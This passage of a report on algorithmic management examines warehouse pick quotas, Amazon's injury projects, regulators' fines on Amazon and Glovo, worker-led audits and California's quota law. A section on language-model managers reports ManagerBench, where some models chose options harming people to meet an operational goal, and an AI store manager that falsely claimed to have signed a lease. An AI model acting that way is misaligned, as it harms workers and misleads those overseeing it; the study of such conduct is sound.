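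If power explains the neglect of workers' needs, that neglect should also depend more on workers' bargaining strength than on technology. Poultry plants offer some support for this, since supervisors there refused toilet breaks without any algorithm, and most of the few workers who felt their needs were respected had a union. The market explanation instead predicts that conditions improve when other jobs are plentiful, and that harsher workplaces have to pay more than gentler ones for the same skills. The second prediction would be fairly easy to check with data on pay and pace of work.

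The remedies differ too. An oversight calls for a better objective or a constraint, and for someone to revise either one as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in their model a machine improves matters if it must leave the attributes missing from its objective unchanged, or if its user keeps updating the objective before the machine has changed the world too much. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their work among several proposals to limit how hard a system optimises. In a warehouse, this could mean a target that stops rising once it is high enough.

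None of this helps if the firm does not want a better objective. More measurement could make things worse, as the Chicago company's swipe-card limit on toilet visits shows. If the power explanation is right, workers need some control over the objective, through bargaining or legal rights.

Someone persuaded by the market objection would rather make firms pay more of the cost, for example through insurance premiums that rise with injuries, or publish injury rates so that applicants can compare employers. In the picker's example, raising the firm's share from 25% to 60% would restore three of the four minutes, but only if the charge led the firm to change its software's target. If the firm pays the premium from a separate budget and the software still maximises picks, the picker will still get no rest.

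## Ways to build a need into the system

Software that maximises picks will protect a picker's rest only if rest enters the system in some form. CEPS's *Algorithmic management isn’t the problem* (2025), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, argues that nothing technical prevents this. Workers could state which tasks they prefer, how many hours a week they want or how much rest they need between shifts, and the software could balance these against cost. A need can take at least five forms in such a system, and they protect workers to very different degrees:

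| Form | How it protects a need | Who usually sets the number |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance | Adds time to the standard for every job | Engineers, under company policy or a union agreement |
| Price | Gives the need a value in the objective, which the software weighs against output | Whoever writes the objective |
| Constraint | Sets a limit that the software may not cross | Management, a law or a union agreement |
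| Claim | Lets a worker take time without giving a reason | The worker, up to any cap |
| Unmeasured time | Keeps some of the worker's time out of the record | Whoever decides what to record |

A pregnant picker who does not want her employer to know is a hard case for all five methods. Suppose she takes 10 seconds per item, a normal pace, and in eight working hours needs six toilet trips outside her scheduled breaks. Each trip takes ten minutes, mostly walking, so she is away for an hour in total. The US Pregnant Workers Fairness Act requires employers to accommodate limitations caused by pregnancy, but only those they know about, so the Act gives her little protection until she tells somebody.

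### An allowance or a price

With the customary 9% allowance, her target is 330 picks an hour, which leaves 40 minutes of the shift for personal needs and recovery from fatigue. If she spends an hour of the shift on toilet trips and takes no rest, she makes 2,520 picks, 4.5% below her target of 2,640.

The firm could raise everyone's allowance enough to cover her needs. Allowing an hour for the toilet plus the original 18 minutes for fatigue would lower the target to about 300 picks an hour. She could keep her need secret, but the firm would lose up to 9% of its output if other pickers also used the extra time. The firm could instead lower the target for her alone, but somebody would want to know why. An allowance works for needs that are similar across workers, such as a drink of water, but fails people whose needs are far from the average.

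If rest has a price, the software can calculate how much to allow. Suppose, as before, that a pick earns the firm 10 cents, so a minute of rest costs it 60 cents. If the objective values every minute of rest at 50 cents, the software allows none, but at 70 cents it stops the work altogether, because each minute of rest is valued above the picks it replaces. A sensible price therefore has to fall with each additional minute of rest. With the values used earlier, which fall from $2.00 for the first minute in an hour to nothing for the sixth, the software allows four minutes.

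In a busy week, the software cuts rest just when the work is heaviest. If each pick now earns 25 cents, a minute of rest costs $1.50 and the software allows only two minutes an hour. This flexibility suits preferences, such as a liking for certain tasks, better than needs. Prices also reflect an average worker. Four minutes an hour gives the pregnant picker 32 minutes in the shift, and she could get more only by persuading someone that her minutes are worth more than other people's.

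### A limit of 341 picks an hour

A constraint still applies in a busy week. But software that maximises output will push right up to the limit the constraint sets, so workers get only as much protection as that limit provides.

Amazon's Project Soteria shows how much this choice matters. By August 2020, the company's leaders had rejected the team's first proposals for reducing injuries. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the team then looked for policies that would "maximize rates/productivity" while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold. For pickers in robotic warehouses, it set the threshold at the existing level of injuries. The highest rate that met this condition was 341 picks an hour, 21% above the rate of 282 at the time.

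For the higher rate, Amazon would also have had to increase unpaid time off by more than 600% and staff its warehouses fully, which meant 26% more people than its operating standard. It would have had to issue many more warnings, even though the same report linked warnings to injuries. The team did a similar exercise for packers and concluded that the changes would not be feasible in three common types of packing job. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted either plan. It could not tell whether 282 and 341 were actual or expected rates, and it noted that Amazon's ergonomists did not take part.

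More leave and full staffing might have reduced injuries if the pace had stayed at 282 picks an hour. But the plan allowed injuries to stay at their existing level, so it raised the pace until they were back there. The team could instead have looked for the fewest injuries at no less than 282 picks an hour, which would have given workers the benefit.

Amazon's version could deliver the same goods with fewer injuries, but only if Amazon used the higher speed to reduce hours of picking. If injuries per shift stayed the same while picks rose by 21%, injuries per item would fall by 17%. A picker who still worked full shifts would be no safer, and 341 picks an hour is 58% above the limit that Project Elderwand later derived from the strain on pickers' backs.

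### Software that withholds work

Elderwand proposed enforcing its limit of 1,940 picks a shift through an existing Amazon program, "Mind & Body Moments". Since May 2021, the program has shown many workers an hourly on-screen message suggesting 30 seconds of stretching, breathing exercises or reflection. Under Elderwand's plan, the software would also have tracked each picker's pace. If someone was working too fast to stay within the limit, it would have stopped assigning items and prompted the picker to take a break.

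The average picker made 2,398 picks in nine working hours, or one every 13.5 seconds, so removing 458 picks would free about 103 minutes a shift for these breaks, or 11 minutes an hour. The team warned that the scheme "could have a huge operational impact" if it started at 25 sites at once, and recommended running a small trial first to check for disruption. It acknowledged that this trial would be too small to show any effect on musculoskeletal disorders.

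Amazon has given the committee two explanations for dropping the plan. Its lawyers first wrote that the breaks suggested by the software were not effective. They later wrote that the software did not work, citing a witness who blamed the way it sampled people's work. The first explanation cannot be about injuries, because the trial was too small to measure them. The technical fault in the second sounds fixable, because the warehouse already records every scan and a program only has to count them. The committee points out that Amazon could also have lowered its targets without any new software.

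The company kept the optional breaks, which it had approved for more than 450 sites by 2021. According to an internal document, they "have not demonstrated any reduction" in recordable musculoskeletal disorders. This is unsurprising, since the breaks last 30 seconds an hour, or four and a half minutes in nine hours. It is also weak evidence against Elderwand's breaks, which would have been more than 20 times as long in total.

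Elderwand's limit would have helped the pregnant picker, although nobody designed it for that. At the average pace of 266 picks an hour, she could spend an hour of a nine-hour shift on toilet trips and still reach 1,940. If the software counted her trips as breaks, her total would look like everyone else's. But she would also need to choose when to stop, because a break that the software imposes at 11:00 is of little use if she needs the toilet at 10:20.

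### Time on request

A worker can claim time away by pressing a button, without answering any questions. The system stops counting, and her target for the day falls in proportion. If she is away for an hour, she has to make 2,310 picks in the remaining seven hours instead of 2,640 in eight, which she can do comfortably.

Employers will want to cap such claims to prevent abuse, but a cap set for the average worker brings back the problem with the allowance. Half an hour a shift would be generous for most pickers but would cover only three of the pregnant picker's six trips. Making the time unpaid would also discourage abuse, but she would lose an hour's wages a day because she is pregnant. Even a generous claim can fail if managers punish people for using it. Such punishment seems to have weakened the right to refuse extra hours under the American scheduling laws.

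The record of her claims may also reveal why she makes them. If she presses the button twice a shift in January and six times a shift in March, a supervisor can guess the reason, and a program that detects changes in behaviour could infer it. The system needs her total only until it has adjusted that day's target. It could then delete her entries and keep a figure for the whole warehouse, which would still show an inspector whether people were using the right.

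### Time without a record

Amazon's older rule on idle time ignored gaps of less than five minutes, but those gaps still lowered a worker's rate. To prevent this, a firm could judge speed by the median time between scans, which is the middle value when all the gaps are sorted by length. The pregnant picker takes 10 seconds over almost every item, so her median is 10 seconds whether she leaves twice or eight times, but her average rises to 11.4 seconds when she spends an hour away.

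A median would also hide a three-hour absence, so the firm would need some other check for long gaps. Workers could lower their median with scanning tricks like those of Amazon's stowers. And if the firm kept no record of pauses, a picker who never got to the toilet would have no evidence to show an inspector.

For a worker who wants to keep her need private, this is still the most promising of the five forms, provided managers do not also compare daily totals, which would show her missing picks. A firm could combine it with a target low enough to leave some slack and a claim for longer absences. She could then use the toilet without revealing anything, and the employer could still find out if somebody had left for the afternoon.

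### Sharing out the lifting

Software can also protect workers through the order in which it assigns tasks. In some warehouses, software assigns pickers their next item through a headset. Bláfoss, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *When the manager is an algorithm*, report that such systems distribute lifting unevenly, which increases the risk of low-back pain for the people who lift most. Their team at Denmark's National Research Centre for the Working Environment is developing an alternative called the "Ergorithm".

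The software gives each pallet a score between 0 and 1. A pallet of heavy goods from nearby shelves might score above 0.5, and one of lighter goods from shelves further apart might score below it. The software alternates between the two kinds to keep each worker's average at 0.5, which constrains how it distributes the work. The light pallets also involve more walking, which may rest the arms much as the walk back did in Taylor's pig-iron yard.

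In preliminary simulations, the Ergorithm spread the lifting more evenly without reducing productivity. Simulations cannot show whether fewer people hurt their backs. The total weight stays the same, so, as with Elderwand's limit on picks, sharing the load reduces injuries overall only if the heaviest days do disproportionate harm. That is plausible, since Bláfoss and colleagues describe very high daily loads as a significant risk factor for low-back pain.

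An equal share is still too much for some people, including many who are pregnant or have a bad back. The researchers suggest the software could consider individual preferences and abilities. To protect privacy, it would have to let anyone ask for lighter pallets without saying why.

### Tired drivers and fatigue sensors

Ride-hailing apps can enforce rest without a supervisor. Uber announced in February 2018 that its US app would log drivers off for six hours after twelve hours of driving. Drivers do not have to admit they are tired, and managers cannot waive the rule on a busy night. But the six hours have to cover the journey home, meals and sleep, and are little more than half the daily rest the EU requires for employees. A driver who needs the money can also switch to a competitor's app. A limit that applied across apps would require the companies to share data on drivers' hours, which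 creates a new privacy problem.

A fixed limit on driving hours treats all drivers alike, although someone with a newborn baby may be too tired to drive safely after four hours. Fatigue sensors are meant to solve this by detecting tiredness, for example with a camera that estimates how much of the time a driver's eyes are closed. But because serious drowsiness is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most alerts false. Suppose that drivers are dangerously drowsy in 20 of every 1,000 hours, and that a camera detects 18 of those hours but raises a false alarm in 5% of the rest. It would produce 67 alerts, of which 49 would be false.

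A false drowsiness alert is only a nuisance unless it goes to a manager, in which case the driver could lose work. EU vehicle safety rules adopted in 2019 require drowsiness warnings in new vehicles, but the system may not share its data with third parties and must delete the data after processing it. Under these rules, a sensor can help drivers without adding surveillance. If alerts count against drivers, they have a reason to cover the camera or wear sunglasses, and the firm learns less about fatigue than before.

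The case for sensors is much weaker in a warehouse than in a vehicle. A driver who nods off for a few seconds can kill someone, so an immediate warning is very valuable. Pickers' fatigue usually builds up more slowly, and accident records already suggest that long stretches without a break are dangerous. An employer can act on that without measuring anybody's body. A wristband that tracked heart rate could also reveal a pregnancy that a picker had kept to herself, because resting heart rate rises during pregnancy.

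### Asking the workers

Many researchers recommend participatory design, in which the people who will work under a system help decide what it does. The Danish team held focus groups with managers and workers while developing the Ergorithm. The workers liked the idea but worried about meeting their performance targets. They also disagreed with the researchers about which pallets were good or bad, because the workers were thinking of their targets and the researchers of physical strain.

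Consulting workers may not reveal what they need when they have a target to meet. If heavy pallets help a picker meet the target, the picker may ask for more of them, and software that follows this preference will do more damage to the picker's back. To learn what people need, a firm may have to ask what they would choose if there were no target, or let them help set the target too.

Consulting workers can reveal what the data leave out. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 gig workers and 21 other people with a stake in India's gig economy. They report that rigid warehouse targets made no allowance for heat and flooding, so workers faced penalties for delays they could not prevent. They recommend that companies involve workers in designing and auditing the platforms. Sum, Shi and Fox (2024), who examine how workers resist monitoring, similarly call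 for worker-led design and policy, because hacks and sympathy from colleagues help workers cope but do little to protect them.

CEPS wants workers to take part before a firm buys or builds a system, while the objective is still easy to change. It also wants their representatives to have expert help so they can question how much weight the software gives to cost. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither guarantees that the firm will listen. Some needs also won't come up in a meeting. A picker who is hiding a pregnancy is unlikely to mention toilet trips in front of her supervisor, so an anonymous survey would serve her better than a focus group.

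### Managers built on language models

An AI manager built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can read a worker's message and respond to circumstances its designers didn't list in advance. In principle, it could make allowances for a bad knee, as a good supervisor does. Whether it does so depends on how much weight it gives to the worker's needs relative to its instructions.

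*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 2,440 invented dilemmas. Each gave a model an operational goal and a choice between two actions. In one scenario, the model managed a farm and could raise the yield with a method that would injure some workers. Other scenarios involved economic, emotional or legal harm, and not all the victims were employees. In a control set, the harmful option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager would accept it. The researchers also repeated the test with an added instruction to achieve the goal because nothing else mattered.

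| Model | Avoided harming people | Avoided it when told only the goal mattered | Accepted damage to objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 90% | 13% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 87% | 76% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 1% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 9% | 97% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 1% | 98% |

The models that did most to protect people also tended to avoid damage to furniture, which would make them poor managers for a different reason. When the researchers asked which option was more harmful, all the models gave answers similar to people's, so those that chose the harmful option had generally recognized the harm but given it too little weight. A short instruction removed almost all the protection Gemini gave people. The goal could outweigh Gemini's concern for people, whereas Claude's concern was closer to a constraint.

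The test allowed only two options, so a model could not look for a third that met the goal safely, as a good manager would. Far more capable models have since replaced all the models tested, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. But the test does show that a model's ability to recognise harm is not enough to protect workers.

Two experiments in 2026 put language models in charge of real employees. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, opened a shop there in April with an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, as its manager. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Andon Labs employs the staff, guarantees their pay and reviews serious decisions.

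NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* reports that the AI agent Luna's first job advertisement offered a discount on merchandise but no health insurance. Luna later saw an employee using a phone during a very quiet hour in security camera images, and tightened the rules on phones. The pause probably cost the shop little, since there were few customers to serve. Luna had a profit target and treated idle time as a problem, much as simpler warehouse software does.

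Luna also handled schedules badly. It lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* describes a better moment, when Luna dropped the planned staffing for a busy weekend but changed course after talking with the team. Luna writes in its blog post *On Running a Real Business* that it changes employees' schedules without human approval. Its own statements are weak evidence, though, because it also told NBC News that it had signed the shop's lease, which a human had signed.

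In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presents the case as an early glimpse of what an AI boss could be like. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training, and it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and assess the worker. Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The worker benefited from this leniency for a while, but nobody could have relied on it, because it came partly from Luna forgetting its own policy.

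The same weakness hurt an employee at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where the manager is Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. *An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café* reports that the company told Mona to run the café profitably and to be friendly and easygoing. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, one barista says that the pay is good, but that Mona sends messages at all hours of the night, forgets holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for purchases himself. Many human managers do such things too, and two small businesses run as experiments cannot show whether AI managers are worse. They do show that an AI manager can be friendly and pay decently but still neglect a worker's time off.

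The barista's problems have simple remedies that do not depend on the model's judgement. The messaging system could hold Mona's messages until morning, and a calendar could store approved holidays and reject any rota that conflicts with them. Both constraints would still apply if the model were told that only profit matters.

The pregnant picker would be harder to help. She could tell a language model in her own words that she needs more breaks, and it might adjust her target at once, but she would have to trust that her employer could not read the conversation.

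## What audits find and miss

The pregnant picker cannot check what her employer's system keeps about her, but an outside auditor sometimes can. An audit checks an employer against a stated standard. How much it helps her depends on whose standard the auditor applies, how much of the evidence the auditor can see, and what happens to an employer who fails. For instance, an inspector who enforces privacy law may read every scan in a warehouse and still have no power to object that the pickers are exhausted.

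### France's fine on Amazon

In November 2019, inspectors from the CNIL, France's data-protection regulator, visited two Amazon warehouses with 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, supervisors could see each worker's latest error, the time of every scan and any interruption, and the system kept these data for 31 days. Amazon sent "awareness letters" to workers who built up too much idle time or whose weekly performance fell by more than 10%.

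The regulator fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million in December 2023. As CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains, it applied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which a firm needs a lawful reason to use personal data and may not collect or keep more than it needs. The CNIL held that three of the indicators had no lawful basis:

| Indicator | What triggered it | Amazon's reason for using it |
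|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Scanning an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one | Storing goods that fast usually means an error or a safety risk |
| "Idle time" | Ten minutes or more without a scan | The cause may be a technical fault, a worker who needs help or an unauthorised break |
| "Latency under ten minutes" | One to ten minutes without a scan | Supervisors cannot check in person that thousands of people start and stop on time |

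The first indicator flags people for working too fast, so it hardly supports the complaint that Amazon rushes them. The CNIL objected that it tracked workers' movements to the second. Its objection to the other two indicators is more relevant to bodily needs, because it was concerned that workers might have to justify any pause, however short. The regulator thought that supervisors already had enough live data to spot problems, and that weekly statistics for each worker would be enough for planning and training. But it accepted that Amazon's business constraints and high performance targets could justify the scanner system itself, and it did not examine whether those targets left time to rest.

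Amazon replied that it measured idle time to investigate problems in the supply chain, not to control a worker's every movement. SecurityWeek reports that the company nevertheless promised to switch off the speed signal and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30. Amazon also told the regulator that it would keep the data for only seven days.

Amazon appealed. In December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that all three indicators were lawful, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). The court upheld the objection to keeping them all for 31 days and cut the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court reasoned that the speed signal detected errors and did not set a working pace. The latency indicator applied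 only just before and after scheduled breaks, and the idle-time indicator excluded pauses shorter than ten minutes.

That last argument is weaker in a large building, where a toilet trip with a four-minute walk each way can easily last 11 minutes, long enough to trigger the indicator. The trip would not have triggered it at the 30-minute threshold Amazon promised, but the ruling leaves the company free to use ten minutes. The court considered workers' right to healthy and safe conditions, but according to PPC Land, its reasons concern the scope and thresholds of the indicators rather than injuries or missed breaks.

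The case took six years from inspection to judgment, but it established how the system worked, in more detail than any worker could have, and limited how long Amazon may keep the results.

### Italy's inspections of Glovo

Italy's data-protection regulator, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, the company that runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy. The first fine, in 2021, was €2.6 million. Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021) reports that Foodinho also had to check that its algorithms for booking shifts and assigning orders did not discriminate.

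The second investigation followed the death of Sebastian Galassi, a rider who had a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. Glovo's system then sent him a message saying it had deactivated his account. Foodinho told the inspectors that an employee had disabled the account by hand so nobody else could use it, and that the automatic message was a mistake. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) adds a detail that only someone with access to the platform could have found. Staff had to choose a reason from a list when they disabled an account, and they had chosen "other" because the list did not include death.

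The inspectors watched employees operate the platform and questioned them about it. They learned that Foodinho had deactivated 6,369 riders' accounts in 2022 and recorded 53,861 blocked accounts. Since only 36,545 riders had completed an order that year, many had probably lost access more than once. Reasons for a block included expired documents, overdue medical checks, accidents at work and too much cash in hand. The system sent the notice automatically, but a person had to review the rider's documents before lifting the block.

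Like Deliveroo, Foodinho scored its riders. In Florence, the number of orders delivered made up 45% of the score, customers' ratings 33%, work during busy weekend evenings 17%, and attendance at booked sessions 5%. The score covered the last 28 days on which a rider had used the platform, so it left out a week at home with flu. Riders could also cancel a session without penalty up to a minute before it began. These rules are more lenient than Deliveroo's, but a tired rider who took long rests or worked shorter days would still deliver fewer orders and lose points.

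The platform also stretched the scores in each city to fill the range from 0 to 5. If the lowest score was 4 and the highest was 5, the rider with 4 got 0. A rider could therefore do well in absolute terms and still come last by a wide margin.

In November 2024 Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. Until August 2023 the app tracked riders' location even when they had closed it, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) lists among the remedies a duty to prevent discriminatory use of customer feedback. That duty could help riders whom customers mark down unfairly, but it does not help riders who lose points by resting.

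### Notes on illness and the toilet

The Garante's most recent case deals much more directly with workers' needs. In February 2026 its inspectors spent four days at an Amazon warehouse that employs about 1,822 people in Passo Corese, near Rome. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, the Garante investigated jointly with the labour inspectorate and the financial police, and the investigation also covered a second site.

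At Passo Corese, software prompted managers to talk to workers who returned from an unplanned absence, and managers typed notes on the conversation into an open text field. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026) quotes notes that mention Crohn's disease, a pacemaker, slipped discs and a sister's brain tumour. Other notes record who had gone on strike. In one, a manager advised monitoring the behaviour of a worker described as decidedly unionised. In another, a manager complained that a worker with low productivity often left the workstation for the toilet and took breaks at the same time as a colleague. Amazon's policy was to keep such notes for ten years after a worker left.

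The inspectors also found four cameras with "BATHROOM" in their names. Amazon said the cameras protected corridors and emergency exits. The Garante found that they made it possible to identify people entering the toilets and the break area, even though a mask hid part of the image, and that other cameras already covered the same passages. It ordered Amazon to stop using the four cameras and the offending notes at once, and to check the notes at every other site that used the platform. The order did not announce a fine, and the investigation was still open. Amazon said it was examining the decision "with the utmost attention", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog bans Amazon logistics unit from using staff personal data* (2026).

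The order bans the notes but not the score that prompts some of the conversations. This score, the Bradford Factor, rises steeply with the number of separate absences:

Bradford Factor = (number of absences)² × total days absent

The formula squares the number of separate absences and multiplies the result by the total days missed. Someone who misses ten days in a row after an operation scores 1² × 10 = 10, while someone with Crohn's disease who misses ten separate days scores 10² × 10 = 1,000. Employers use the formula because short, unplanned absences are hard to cover and may be less genuine, but many chronic illnesses cause such absences. Workers are right to want their diagnoses out of the file, and the Garante had good grounds to protect them. But privacy law can remove the reason for an absence and leave the absence in the count, so the next manager sees a high score with no explanation.

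### Audits by workers

Workers cannot force a company to reveal how its software works, but they can pool the information it sends them. In 2020 the US grocery delivery company Shipt replaced its couriers' simple pay formula, $5 plus 7.5% of the order's value, with one they could not check. Willy Solis, a Shipt worker in Texas, joined with other workers, the labour group Coworker.org and Dana Calacci, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to find out how their pay had changed.

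Workers texted screenshots of their receipts to an automated service, which read the figures and compared each payment with what the old formula would have paid. A $100 order would once have paid $12.50, so a payment of $11 meant a cut of 12%. Across thousands of receipts, about 40% of the workers who took part were earning at least 10% less than before. Shipt said that the new formula reflected the effort each order took. The receipts could not disprove this, because they did not contain the formula, and the workers had chosen to take part. But they showed that many workers were earning less, which Shipt's averages could have hidden.

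EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* describes how researchers analysed the Glovo app's network traffic, meaning the data a rider's phone sends and where it goes. They found that the app was sharing riders' movements and activities with third parties that Glovo had not disclosed, and they say the Garante's investigation confirmed this. This kind of test needs no permission from the company, but it only examines data the phone sends, so it cannot show how the company's servers use a rider's location to assign work.

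Warehouse workers could adapt the Shipt method to breaks. If 200 workers at the same site recorded their breaks and any warnings they received, then pooled these records, they could estimate how often toilet trips led to discipline. An employer could fairly object that workers with warnings would be the most eager to join. The group could partly answer this by recruiting from a random list of workers, if it had one.

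### A bias audit with a good score

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit before they use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and divides each rate by that of the group it selects most often:

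impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

The law sets no pass mark. Many auditors look to an older federal guideline, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem.

Suppose a warehouse uses a tool based on pick rates to choose supervisors from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 40 of whom are pregnant. The tool promotes 10% of the men (100) and 10% of the women who are not pregnant (96 of 960). It promotes none of the pregnant women, because their toilet trips have lowered their rates. Women's overall selection rate is therefore 9.6%, and the impact ratio is 0.96, close to a perfect score of 1. The audit would not show that pregnant women were excluded, because the required categories do not include pregnancy. If the warehouse also stopped everybody's breaks, and this slowed men and women equally, the ratio would not change.

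A city can reasonably pass a discrimination law that does not cover rest, but an employer would be wrong to present a good impact ratio as evidence that its system treats people well. The law covers hiring and promotion, so it also excludes software that only sets the pace of work or issues warnings. Even for hiring and promotion, the law has had little visible effect. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that it does not apply to their tools.

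### What the injury log leaves out

US injury logs come closer to checking whether a need is met, because they count physical harm and follow a public standard. But the employer keeps the log, and the count depends heavily on what qualifies as first aid, which employers do not have to record. Under OSHA's rules, first aid includes ice, bandages, massage and ordinary doses of non-prescription painkillers, however often the worker needs them. Physiotherapy and prescription drugs count as medical treatment, which employers must record.

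A picker who strains a shoulder may get ice from the warehouse's first-aid room every day for three weeks without appearing in the injury log, as long as the picker stays in the same job. If a doctor sees the same shoulder on the first day and forbids heavy lifting, the employer must record it. Suppose 100 of a warehouse's 1,000 full-time workers strain something in a year. If 40 of them get medical treatment or lighter duties, the recordable rate is 4.0 per 100 workers, but if 65 do, it is 6.5. A difference in referrals alone can produce a gap in injury rates as large as the one between Amazon and other warehouses.

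Workers told the Senate staff that first-aid staff at Amazon had delayed sending them to doctors. On-site first aid also has a legitimate purpose, since prompt care can keep a small strain from getting worse. Pressure to keep injuries off the log exists well beyond Amazon. In a 2009 GAO survey of occupational health practitioners, more than a third said company officials or workers had asked them for treatment that was inadequate for the injury but would keep it from being recorded.

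In December 2022 OSHA cited Amazon for 14 record-keeping violations at six warehouses, including failing to record injuries, misclassifying them and recording them late, and proposed penalties of $29,008. Amazon said that these were a small number of administrative errors and that it was confident in its figures. It had earlier argued that its injury rate looked high because it recorded injuries aggressively and was cautious about letting people return to work. If competitors record a smaller share of their injuries, part of the gap between their rates and Amazon's reflects differences in record-keeping. The citations do not show how many injuries are missing from the records at Amazon or anywhere else.

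Surveys find far more injuries than employers' injury logs. In Gutelius and Pinto's survey, about 41% of the Amazon workers had been injured at some point while working there. At the official 2023 rate of 6.5 recordable cases per 100 full-time workers a year, it would take nearly eight years for 41% of a group to have had a recordable injury, and few warehouse workers stay that long. Much of the difference is legitimate, because the survey also counted injuries that needed only first aid. Some comes from injuries that workers never reported, perhaps because they feared losing shifts. Injured workers may also have been more willing to answer the survey. The survey is better for estimating how many workers get hurt at all, and the logs are better for estimating how many are hurt badly enough to need treatment or different work, provided that the employer refers injured workers for care and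 records their injuries properly.

### What an audit of needs would measure

To check whether pickers get their breaks, an auditor could start with the scans. For each shift, the auditor would find the longest stretch a picker worked without a pause of at least five minutes, then report how often that stretch exceeded two hours. Frozen scanners will cause some of the apparent pauses, so the auditor would have to compare the pauses with fault records and ask a sample of pickers, away from their supervisors, what they were doing.

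Privacy rules complicate audits of rest, because weekly totals of the kind the CNIL preferred cannot show when in a shift a picker rested. The firm could calculate the longest stretch without rest for each shift before it deletes the scans, and keep only the distribution for the whole warehouse. The auditor could then test the calculation on a few days of fresh data.

Toilet access needs a different approach, because logging toilet visits would be intrusive. The auditor could take a random sample of warnings for idle time and ask each worker in confidence how much of that time they spent using the toilet. If 20 of 100 warned workers would have stayed below the limit without those minutes, the firm is punishing toilet use, whatever its official policy. The auditor should also sample workers with no warnings, since some may have avoided them only by drinking less or waiting until the end of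 the shift to use the toilet.

For injuries, the log would also need to record the target the worker had to meet in the weeks before the injury. The auditor could then compare injury rates at different required speeds, and survey workers confidentially about pain to catch what the log misses. The auditor must compare only workers who do the same job. Amazon's envelope packers had targets of up to 600 items an hour, while people who lift heavy boxes handle far fewer, so an auditor who combined the two groups might well conclude that higher targets are safer.

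## What the law requires

Several American states now require warehouses to tell workers their quotas, and they also ban quotas that leave no time for breaks. An auditor needs to know the quotas to compare injuries at different required speeds. Some other laws require a person to check what software recommends, and others rely on an employer's general duty to keep workers safe. None of these laws sets a maximum number of picks per hour, so anyone challenging a quota, warning or pace has to show that it breaks a broader rule.

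### California's ban on impossible quotas

California's warehouse quota law, Assembly Bill 701, took effect on 1 January 2022. It covers employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across warehouses in the state. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2021) defines a quota as a required speed, number of tasks or amount of material, set for a period no longer than a shift, that a worker can be disciplined for missing. Employers must give each worker a written description of every quota and the possible penalties.

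Under California's warehouse quota law, Assembly Bill 701, workers do not have to meet a quota that prevents them from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet (including reasonable time to walk there and back) or following safety laws. The next sentence of the law bans discipline for missing certain quotas, but it mentions only breaks, safety laws and undisclosed quotas, not toilet use. It would be odd to forbid a quota and still let an employer punish people for missing it. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* treats both the quota and the discipline as unlawful, though an employer could still argue in court that the legislature left toilets out of the second sentence on purpose.

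The department's guidance also offers a usable test. A quota is too high if a worker who takes breaks, goes to the toilet and follows safety rules will then miss it. Suppose a warehouse measures its quota over eight working hours, leaving out scheduled breaks:

| Quota per hour | Time left in the shift at 10 seconds per item | Time left at 10.9 seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | none | cannot meet the quota |
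| 330 | 40 minutes | none |
| 300 | 80 minutes | 44 minutes |

The quota of 360 fails the test for both pickers. At 330, the faster picker can make four ten-minute toilet trips and the slower one cannot make any. The pregnant picker who needs six trips would miss a quota of 330 even at the faster speed. The law protects "an employee", which suggests that a quota can be lawful for most pickers and unlawful for her. But the law does not specify whose speed to use. If the test uses each worker's actual speed, a worker could make any quota unlawful by deliberately working slowly. If it uses an average speed, slower workers lose their protection.

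The ban may not cover limits on idle time, because they do not directly specify a speed, a number of tasks or an amount of material. The law counts time spent following safety rules as productive, but has no similar provision for toilet trips. A picker could therefore meet a lawful quota and still get a warning for the time she spent going to the toilet.

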